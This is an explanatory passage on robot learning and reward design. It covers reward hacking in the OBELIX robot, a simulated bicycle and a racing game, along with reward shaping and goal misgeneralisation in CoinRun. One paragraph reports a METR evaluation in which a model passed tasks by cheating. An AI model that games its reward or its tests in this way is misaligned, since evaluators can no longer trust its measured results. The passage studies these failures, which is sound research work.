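Engineers still write a lot of code around the network. At Huang's station, the policy outputs joint angles, and a fixed formula converts them into motor positions using offsets and limits that a person measured during calibration. Chen and colleagues needed a separate adapter for each model to scale its sensor readings and movements. Designers also decide how to divide the work. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a separate planner interprets the instruction, so a change of wording never reaches the part that moves the arm. Changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered that policy's success rate by less than two points, but moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

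Some robot behaviours may be better left unlearned. In *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics*, Fabisch, Petzoldt and colleagues (2019) argued that classical methods often suffice. If engineers have an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, they can use a planner to find a movement without practice. Without learning, a robot can avoid collisions almost perfectly using distance sensors, whereas a learned version offers no guarantee of safety and has to make mistakes while it learns. Hand-written programs also suit repetitive factory work. Even in robot soccer, which changes from second to second, hand-written behaviours had been the state of the art for about two decades.

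Fabisch and colleagues also thought that machine learning was poor at coordinating behaviours. They preferred whole-body control, which calculates all the joint movements together from a list of prioritised tasks. This was a better way of carrying out the priorities, but engineers still had to set them by hand, so the arbitration problem remained.

Much of what the survey reported about learned skills is now out of date. Its examples included a robot that flipped pancakes without accounting for the pancake's position, and a grasping system that handled many objects but only from a certain camera angle. Today a single network can learn hundreds of tasks, choose among them from a written instruction and carry out sequences such as setting a breakfast tray. Switching between reaching and grasping no longer requires a hand-written condition. However, some models still depend on the camera angle,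 and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that most systems are still built and evaluated for a stated set of tasks, settings and platforms.

The argument about safety is nearly as strong as it was. A policy that fails in a third of its runs after somebody moves the furniture should not be the only thing that keeps a robot arm from hitting a person. A hand-written limit on speed or force can work even if the robot doesn't identify its situation, because the same limit is acceptable in nearly every situation. Stopping can cause problems, as it did for the robot that waited all night behind a bed, but it is often less harmful than a confident wrong movement.

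### Exceptions to a learned rule

In the tests so far, the right action in an unfamiliar situation mostly followed the same pattern as in training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) studied how simulated robots learn an exception to a pattern.

Each robot had two wheels, an arm and a very coarse camera, and received commands such as "push red cube". Each command combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes. The robots practised 60 of the 180 possible commands. A robot earned a reward for carrying out the command and for trying actions with unpredictable results, which Tinker and colleagues call curiosity. In an experiment without exceptions, the robots then carried out 85% of the 120 commands they had never practised. They had learned what each word meant and could combine the words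 in new ways.

The researchers then swapped the meanings of two commands, "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole", so that a robot that heard one was rewarded for doing the other. Nine of ten robots succeeded at first, then got worse, then recovered to a higher level than before. All ten robots in a comparison group, which learned the same two commands without the swap, improved steadily. If the swap had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in ten thousand experiments.

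An exception is harder to learn than a new case because the general pattern gives the wrong answer for it. Suppose a learner keeps a single score for how to respond to "watch", adding 1 for each command where watching was right and subtracting 1 where it was wrong. After nine ordinary commands and one swapped one, the average is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$, so the learner watches in all ten cases and gets the swapped one wrong. If the tenth command had been new but not swapped, the score from the other nine would have given the right answer. To handle the exception, the learner has to treat the magenta pillar separately, but nine of the ten commands provide no evidence for doing so.

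This also explains the dip. Early on, the robots had memorised commands one at a time, so the exceptions caused no special trouble. As they began to generalise, they applied the pattern to the exceptions too. Tinker and colleagues examined one robot's internal representations of the commands. Halfway through training, the robot grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands, and by the end it had moved it next to the "be near" commands. Children do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", and later "went" again.

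Recovery was far from complete. At the end of training, the robots carried out 83% of the practised commands, 74% of the unpractised ones and only 51% of the exceptions, with individual robots ranging from 5% to 90%. The study tested only two exceptions, on ten simulated robots. The robots were also rewarded for following the exception from the start, so they only had to abandon a generalisation they had made themselves, without the added difficulty of a wrong reward.

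### Letting a robot revise its own categories and routines

Even robots that learn well usually keep the inputs and categories that their designers gave them. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, proposes that robots should revise these too, and lists what may change at time $t$:

$$O_t = \{X_t, Y_t, M_t, A_t, R_t\}$$

$X_t$ is the set of input features, $Y_t$ the set of output categories, $M_t$ the learning model, $A_t$ the action routines and $R_t$ the relations among them. When the robot keeps making errors or meets something that fits no category, a "thinking" module identifies which part may be at fault and what evidence to collect. The learning module then proposes a change, which the robot adopts only if it passes a check meant to keep a single odd observation from becoming a new category.

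Su tested the idea in four simple simulations, each repeated 30 times, rather than on a physical robot. In the first, a program had to distinguish bananas, apples, cups and bottles by shape and size alone, and was 42% accurate. When it could add features and check them, it reached 84.5%, compared with 70.4% for a version that added features at random. In the second, oranges fitted none of the program's three categories, and it created a fourth in every run. In another, it learned which sources of evidence were useful to consult, and its share of useful choices rose from 27% to 97%.

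The remaining simulation involved setting a washing machine to quick wash. The program shortened a 13-step routine to 4 steps by studying earlier successful runs. A trial-and-error learner found an equally short routine in slightly fewer attempts, but 29% of them failed. A physical robot would benefit from avoiding those failures, though the comparison favours the program because it started with successful examples.

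The proposal is sensible, and the results show that the procedure can work when the missing piece is on a list, which Su supplied. The program chose new features from colour, texture, position and weight, and chose evidence from ten named sources. It never had to discover that colour exists or build a detector for it from raw pictures. These experiments did not test those tasks, which are much closer to the problem that open surroundings pose.

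Su's introduction mentions task goals among the things designers usually fix in advance, but the list of revisable parts has no separate entry for a goal or reward. The robot accepts a shorter washing routine because the routine still reaches the quick-wash programme. It has no step for finding out whether the clothes needed a different programme.

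## Why a built-in objective differs from the intended goal

Designers often find it easier to recognise success than to program the behaviour that achieves it. OBELIX's reward for pushing depends only on whether the robot is still touching something and still moving forward. The learning program works out which turns to make.

A reward function is also a short list of hand-written rules, except that it assigns each situation a number instead of an action, so it has gaps for the same reasons other rules do. Mataric (1996) observed in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* that reinforcement learning hides the designer's knowledge in the reward function, often in an ad hoc form, instead of making it explicit.

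A gap in a reward can also do more harm than a gap in a controller. In an unforeseen situation, a hand-programmed robot does whatever its other rules happen to produce. A learning robot tries many actions and repeats the ones that score well, so if a gap gives a useless action a high score, the robot may well discover that action and keep doing it.

### Scoring what sensors can measure

Designers use proxies because they can't measure the goal directly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, gives the example of driving. Good driving has no perfect definition, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so designers can at least reward an automated car for avoiding accidents. This is a reasonable proxy, but a car that never leaves the garage would also satisfy it perfectly.

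The same paper illustrates another proxy, the squared distance to a destination:

$$r = -\lVert x - x_d \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the agent's position and $x_d$ is the destination. An agent gets $-9$ when it is 3 metres away and $-1$ when it is 1 metre away. If the destination is on the far side of a maze, the agent may learn to go around the maze instead of through it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Whether it is a fault depends on the purpose of the maze. Going around is a good solution if the agent only needs to reach the other side, but it defeats the purpose of a navigation test, and the formula gives the same score in both cases.

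Proxies cause trouble in evaluation as well as in training. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust, so the exact ratio between them means little. But how cheating is scored should not normally change a result that much, and it did so here because the model could pass tasks without doing them as intended.

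### OBELIX's reward for finding boxes

Mahadevan and Connell defined a box as something that OBELIX could push and could distinguish from obstacles such as walls. In practice they used cartons about a foot across. The reward for finding boxes used neither part of this definition. OBELIX got 3 points for driving forward and getting a near echo, lost 1 for driving forward without one, and got 0 for turning. It would therefore also get 3 points for driving forward with a wall, a chair or a person's leg a foot ahead.

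Mahadevan and Connell knew this, and described the reward as encouraging the robot to go toward objects. They may not have had a better option, since boxes were very difficult to detect with sonar. The other behaviours partly made up for this. When OBELIX drove up to a wall, the pushing behaviour took over, the wall did not move, and the robot registered that it was stuck. But each behaviour learned from its own reward, so the penalty for staying stuck counted only against the behaviour for getting unstuck. The finding behaviour kept its 3 points for the wall, so its reward did not teach it to prefer boxes.

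The robot's reward also allows a pointless loop that yields a net gain in reward. This follows from the published numbers, but Mahadevan and Connell did not report that OBELIX behaved this way. Suppose the robot faces a wall just beyond the range of the near readings, with open floor behind it. OBELIX could turn by at most 45 degrees at a time, so turning around takes four actions.

| Step | Actions | Reward |
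|---|---|---|
| Drive towards the wall, into near range | 1 | +3 |
| Turn round | 4 | 0 |
| Drive away | 1 | −1 |
| Turn back | 4 | 0 |
| **Whole loop** | **10** | **+2** |

A robot that repeated this would average 0.2 points per action without ever touching a box. The learned finding behaviour, with clustering, averaged 0.16.

Discounting later rewards does not remove the incentive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value $V$ of repeating the loop forever, counted from the approach, satisfies

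$$V = 3 - 0.9^5 + 0.9^{10}\,V$$

which gives about 3.7. The penalty comes five actions after the approach and the next approach comes ten actions after it, hence the exponents. A robot that approached the wall once and then turned on the spot forever would get only 3.

OBELIX probably would not have found this loop in a run of 2,000 steps, because the loop required ten particular actions in order and there were quicker ways to earn 3 points. The reward was also one of three that together outperformed a single reward for pushing. The single reward was closer to what the designers wanted, though pushing a light chair would also have earned it. However, the robot seldom received it. Designers therefore have a good reason to add rewards for intermediate steps, despite the risk.

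### Rewarding progress

Adding rewards for subgoals is called *reward shaping*. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook warning against using the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal. They warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals may find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

A simulated bicycle became the standard example. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance and then ride to a target a kilometre away. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each correction over recent actions. One neural network kept the bicycle upright, and another steered it towards the target.

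Balancing a bicycle is hard to learn. Randløv and Alstrøm counted it as learned when an agent kept the bicycle up for 1,000 seconds. According to Cook (2004), an earlier reinforcement-learning agent still could not ride straight after 1,700 practice rides. If an agent were rewarded only for reaching the goal, it would have to balance for a kilometre and happen to go the right way before it learned anything about steering.

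Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for getting closer to the target. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward indefinitely without finishing the task.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent starts 1,000 metres from the target, gets one point for each metre it moves closer, and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, far from the target, each lap takes it about 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back, earning it about 60 points. After 17 laps it has about 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would get for riding straight to the target, and it can keep gaining points for as long as the bicycle stays upright. The designers wanted the agent to reach the target, but this reward gives it more points for circling.

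The same paper describes an agent in a racing game that received rewards for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed a lap.

Later designers tried to prevent this kind of loop by restricting when an agent could earn the extra reward. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moved through a city from one street panorama to the next. It received the full reward $r^g$ for getting within 100 metres of its destination, and early rewards from 200 metres:

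$$r_t = \max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{200-d_t}{100}\right)\right) r^g$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the destination in metres, so the agent could earn half the full reward at a panorama 150 metres away. It could earn an early reward only once at each panorama, and only while it was getting closer. The designers added these conditions to stop it from repeatedly collecting early rewards around the destination.

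The conditions rule out endless circling, but the designers acknowledged that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one. For example, an agent that passes panoramas at 180, 160, 140 and 120 metres collects $0.2+0.4+0.6+0.8$, or twice the full reward, before it arrives. A longer street with an extra panorama at 170 metres adds 0.3. The researchers reported only the rewards for reaching the destination, which kept this flaw out of their comparisons.

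Shaping is common in research on automated driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 papers and found, with high confidence, that 13 of them used it. Four penalised the car for straying from the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes. These penalties describe what good driving usually looks like rather than what it is meant to achieve. A good driver usually stays in the lane, but leaves it to get past a broken-down lorry.

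*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how a reward for staying near the centre of the lane helps a car learn quickly to stay on the road but, combined with rewards for safety, can leave it persistently following slow traffic. The car is already centred and safe, and starting to overtake would reduce its reward. The survey endorses the advice that rewards should measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them, but accepts that shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, remains effective in practice. It calls the design of good rewards an open problem.

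### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these loops. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

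on top of its ordinary reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is the change in potential, so the agent gives back whatever it gained when it returns to a state with lower potential. In a loop that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_n = s_0$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big] = \Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0) = 0$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

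In OBELIX's loop, suppose the potential is 3 when a central front sonar has a near echo and 0 otherwise. Driving towards the wall still earns 3 points, but the robot loses them once it turns far enough that the echo disappears. Driving away and turning back earn nothing, so the loop yields 0 instead of 2. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the target. A lap would then earn 60 points on the way in and lose 60 on the way out, while the ride to the target would still earn 1,000. In the city, a potential that rises from 0 at 200 metres to $r^g$ at 100 metres would give every route from outside that area the same total, however many panoramas it passed.

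With a discount factor below 1, the extra rewards in a loop no longer add up to zero if each counts equally. But an agent discounts later rewards, and the discounted total after $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials stay within fixed limits, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks towards zero as the agent takes more steps. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gets the same adjustment, and the policies that were best before are still best.

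The rule concerns changes in potential, which are easy to confuse with the potential itself. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares the two on a robot locomotion task, uses the term "direct shaping" for giving the robot the current value of $\Phi$ at every step. Under direct shaping, a robot could stand beside a box and collect 3 points per step. Potential-based shaping would give it nothing for standing there if $\gamma = 1$, and a slightly negative reward if $\gamma$ is lower.

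Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that do not have this form, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular environment, such as a penalty for changing lanes on a road where the car never needs to change lanes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same.

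The guarantee is only as good as the reward underneath. Suppose the designer of the hospital robot adds a potential that rises as the robot approaches the ward door. The robot may learn its route much sooner, but its score still counts an arrival as a delivery, so it also learns sooner to leave with the parcel on its tray. (A robot can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a separate problem.)

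OBELIX's finding behaviour has a different difficulty, because its only reward was for approaching objects. If the designers had replaced that reward with a change in potential, no underlying reward would have remained, and every policy, including sitting still, would have been equally good in the long run. They would have had to add the change in potential to a reward for pushing, such as the one the single behaviour used.

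The guarantee also covers only the best policies, and a physical robot may stop learning long before it finds one. If the potential is the straight-line distance to the ward and a wall stands in the way, the robot may spend much of its practice driving at the wall. With enough practice it would still find the way round, so a poor potential slows learning but does not change what the robot eventually learns.

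### Progress measures on foraging robots

Mataric had tested rewards for progress on physical robots before this theory appeared. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Mataric, 1994) and related work from the same period, up to four of her puck-collecting robots learned at the same time. They already had four behaviours (wandering, going home, spreading out and resting) and had to learn when to use each. Each robot distinguished 16 situations, according to whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether it was near another robot, and whether an internal clock indicated night. With four behaviours for each situation, a robot had only 64 numbers to learn, far fewer than OBELIX had.

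Each robot received rewards for events such as picking up a puck, dropping it at home or being at home when the night ended, and penalties for dropping a puck elsewhere or ending the night away from home. Two progress measures also added or subtracted points. While carrying a puck, the robot gained points for moving closer to home and lost points for moving away. Near another robot, it gained points for increasing the distance between them and lost points otherwise.

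Mataric compared three methods in 60 trials of 15 minutes each, 20 for each method, and checked how much of the correct policy the robots had learned:

| Method | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with a reward only for dropping a puck at home | At most a third |
| Rewards for several events | About 60% on average |
| Rewards for several events, with progress measures | At least two thirds |

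These results support rewarding intermediate steps, but they do not isolate the effect of the rewards. The two more successful methods added up the points each behaviour had earned in each situation instead of using Q-learning. The progress measures also did more than give points. The program ended a behaviour that made no progress for a set time and tried another, which probably helped the robots explore. Mataric had worked out the "correct policy" by hand and tested it against alternatives, so the percentages measure agreement with her policy rather than the number of pucks that reached home.

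None of the robots appears to have driven in circles as the bicycle did. The penalty for moving away from home removed most of the incentive, and a hand-written reflex dropped the puck as soon as the robot reached home, which switched off the measure of progress towards home. But this measure differs slightly from the form that Ng and colleagues later described, because it recorded only whether the robot had moved closer, not how far. If the robot gained or lost one point at each check, it could approach home slowly over ten checks, drive the same distance away over five, and end up where it started with five extra points. Mataric reported no such behaviour, and the robots may not have varied their speed enough for it to matter.

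In one robot's final table, the highest-scoring behaviour matched the correct policy in 15 of the 16 situations. The exception was when the robot was carrying a puck near another robot during the day. It should have gone home, but wandering scored 100 and going home scored 95. This may have happened because the robot earned points for any movement away from the other robot, whether or not it brought the puck closer to home. Mataric noted that several behaviours worked about equally well near another robot, so the error probably did little harm.

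The progress measures also worked despite a lot of noise. Radio delays often caused errors in a robot's estimate of its position, so it got points for progress it had not made. The robots still learned quickly what to do while carrying a puck. They were slower to learn how to find pucks, because a robot could wander correctly for a long time before it came across one. Home was in a known place, so Mataric could measure a robot's distance from it, but there was no similar measure of progress toward finding a puck.

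### Whether rewards are hard to write

The cases so far suggest that rewards are difficult to write, but they all involve experts writing rewards for robots and environments with many possible behaviours. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested people without AI expertise on much simpler tasks. In one experiment, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward.

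A goal in this study was a list of facts that should be true at the end, much like the formula that Shakey's planner received. A reward was a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true, such as 50 points for ending the task with the robot holding the suitcase. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. To check a reward, the researchers calculated which behaviour would score highest under it and compared that behaviour with the video.

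Participants got 21 of 45 rewards right but only 8 of 45 goals, although goals were expected to be easier. The most common mistake in the goals was to list facts that had been true only temporarily. For example, a participant might include "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. Rewarding an intermediate step can be harmless, but including that step in the final goal makes the goal impossible to achieve.

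This advantage disappeared in two further experiments. In one, the videos highlighted which facts became false, and five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In the other, 15 people scored only facts, not actions, for the suitcase task, and got 10 of 15 right with each method. A separate group was given an objective and predicted what a robot would do by choosing one of three videos. They were right 42 times out of 45 for goals and 41 for rewards.

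The participants still preferred goals. In the first experiment, they took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. This fits the idea that people find rewards unfamiliar, but it does not show that they write rewards less accurately.

Rani and colleagues used small samples and call their findings preliminary. The study is still decent evidence against the simple claim that ordinary people can't understand or write reward functions. It is weaker evidence that rewards are easy to get right, because participants got between a third and about half of them wrong even in tiny worlds.

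The tasks also left out the main difficulties that the robots' designers faced. Participants had a complete list of the relevant facts, all of which the simulated robot could detect. They watched the behaviour they were meant to produce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted in situations they had not seen. The researchers point out that an agent in these tasks could not get stuck in a loop, as happened with the bicycle. OBELIX's designers could write scores in a table, but they had no sensor reading that reliably distinguished a box from a wall.

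## Why a salient built-in objective resists later learning

Designers who find that a robot's reward is wrong can add another reward for what they want and let the robot keep learning. Whether this works depends on the old objective's *salience*, which is how strongly it shapes the robot's behaviour. An objective can be salient because it has a large weight in the reward, the robot already has a strong habit of serving it, or it depends on a feature that the robot detects easily. More practice can eventually break a habit, but it does not change a weight, so engineers need to know why the objective is salient.

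### A large weight in the reward

Suppose the designers leave a built-in objective $B$ in place and add a reward $T$ for the task. The total reward for a course of action $a$ is

$$R(a) = w\,B(a) + T(a)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the built-in objective. If the built-in objective favours $a$ and the task favours $b$, then $b$ earns more in total only if

$$T(b) - T(a) > w\,\big[B(a) - B(b)\big]$$

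Suppose the hospital robot has a built-in penalty of one point, multiplied by a weight $w$, for passing close to anything, and the hospital later adds a reward of four points for prompt delivery. A bed blocks half the corridor, and squeezing past it incurs the penalty once. If $w$ is 1, the robot gains four points and loses one, so it squeezes past. If $w$ is 5, it would gain four points and lose five, so it waits. In an empty corridor the penalty never applies and the robot delivers promptly whatever the weight, so a hospital that tested it only there would conclude that the new reward had worked.

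It is easy to underestimate the weight of a built-in reward that the robot receives often. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step adds up to $0.1/(1-0.99)$, or 10 points, which is more than a single four-point reward for a delivery.

Waiting behind the bed earns a robot the most under the combined reward, so a robot that waits there is not, strictly speaking, resisting learning. Further practice will only make it wait more reliably.

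### A strong habit

A robot can also be slow to change when the reward clearly favours the new action. Many learning programs store a preference for each action and convert the preferences into probabilities with a formula called a softmax. With two actions, if the preference for the old one exceeds the preference for the new one by $h$, the robot chooses the new one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{h}}$$

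Its average reward is $J = p\,r_{\text{new}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{old}}$. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the preferences in whatever direction raises $J$, by an amount proportional to how steeply $J$ rises. Here the slope is

$$-\frac{dJ}{dh} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

With no preference between the actions, $p$ is 0.5 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. With a preference of 5 for the old action, $p$ is about 0.0067 and $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0066, so the same difference in reward produces a push towards the new action that is about 38 times smaller. With a preference of 10, the push is about 5,500 times smaller than with no preference.

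The push is weak because the robot hardly ever tries the new action. At a preference of 5, it does so about once in 149 choices. If each update is small, a robot that starts with this preference needs about 13 times as many updates to reach a 90% chance of choosing the new action as a robot that starts with no preference.

Q-learning differs somewhat because the size of each correction does not depend on how likely the action was, but the robot still has to try the action. OBELIX chose an action at random in 10% of its steps, so it tried each of its five actions at least 2% of the time, however poor the estimate.

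A robot that learns by imitating an operator raises $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the demonstrated action. The slope of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which is 0.5 with no preference and 0.993 with a preference of 5 for the old action. Because the slope is larger when the demonstrated action is unlikely, a habit that almost stops trial-and-error learning does not slow learning from demonstrations.

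### An easily detected feature

A robot can pursue the wrong thing even if its reward is exactly right, because it learns from whatever features happened to accompany the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

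This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that started falling into pits would instead have lost the abilities themselves. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, only slightly above the baseline of 55.50%. Most of the coins it got were simply on its way.

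In training, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor either. Moving right appears to have been easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. A little variety was not enough in a maze where the goal appeared near the upper right corner, and agents kept relying on its location until it could appear across quite a large region.

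An agent can also learn to value a step towards the reward. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

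The CoinRun agent had also learned two different wrong goals. One part of its program, the critic, estimated future reward, and another, the actor, chose the movements. The critic gave the highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, an actor with the same goal would have stopped there, but the agent's actor went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Fixing the critic's estimates could therefore still leave an actor that ran to the right.

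It is hard to predict which features an agent will find easiest. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour is more salient than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) checked this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that when the original game's images were shrunk for the agent, the lines became invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time.

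With equally visible objects, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to a yellow gem. The agents received each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents that had found the yellow line through the green channel later chose green things, while those that had used the red channel chose red or yellow things. Which channel an agent used could depend only on the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. This explanation accounts for much but not all of the behaviour, since an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

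### Goals that persist through a second stage of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to a learned goal when an agent then trains on another. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. The maze changed every time, so an agent could not memorise a route.

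The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

To find out what the agents had come to value, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran 100 episodes for each pair. These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so they could easily have behaved erratically.

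An agent's choices were consistent enough to describe as preferences, even between objects it had never seen. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would choose. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

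Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect. The agent trained on a red cross later went for crosses more than for red things. Some agents did the reverse, such as the one trained on a red diamond, which went for red things more than for diamonds. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the walls were also black. The general result is the opposite of what the yellow gem seemed to show, but the two studies used different networks, shapes and colours, so neither ranking is likely to hold for robots in general.

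Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still preferred blue things and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Across the two-stage agents, features found only in the first goal remained much more attractive than they would have been without the first stage.

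When the old and new goals shared a feature, the agent developed a weaker preference for whatever was new. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for the cross shape was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red objects, so it had little to gain from learning about the shape.

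The first goal did persist, but it is easy to overinterpret this. In 88 of the 96 two-stage runs, the two goals were different and the first never appeared in the second stage, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value it. Reward on the new task often dropped when the goal changed but then recovered quickly. The agents learned the new goal and kept the old one as well, which nobody would notice without testing them on both.

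### A simple model of how values build up

Brown and Young's explanation treats the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until the total reaches a fixed target. Suppose that the target is 1, that all values start at zero, and that the agent learns about every feature equally fast:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
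| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the agent starts the second stage with a value of 0.50 for red, so a red cross is already halfway to the target. Red and cross split the remaining 0.50. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. If the two goals shared no feature, the order would make no difference in this example, and Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order in such cases.

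The full model replaces equal learning with a table of numbers, $S$, that describes how easily the agent learns about each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The values depend on a short list of hidden variables $\mathbf{w}$, which change during training in proportion to

$$(1-\tau v)\;p(1-p)\;S^{T}\phi$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of the goal object, $v$ is the object's current value, $p$ is the probability that the agent goes for it, and $\tau$ is a constant. The factor $p(1-p)$ also slowed the change of a strong habit earlier. The factor $1-\tau v$ falls to zero when the value reaches the target $1/\tau$ (about 1.43 with the fitted constant), which is why the agent learns so little from an object it already values.

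With the fitted table and the hidden variables starting at zero, training on a red cross puts about 67% of the value on the cross and 33% on red. Training on a red diamond puts about 56% on red. So the model reproduces the exception as well as the general rule.

Ten hidden variables describe each agent, whose network has 4.8 million weights, and one set of 57 fitted numbers serves all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices, with lower figures being better:

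| Version of the model | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Predicts every outcome equally often | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, which is good evidence that early goals matter. The evidence that their order matters is much weaker, since a model that ignores order fits the full set almost as well. Brown and Young accept that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

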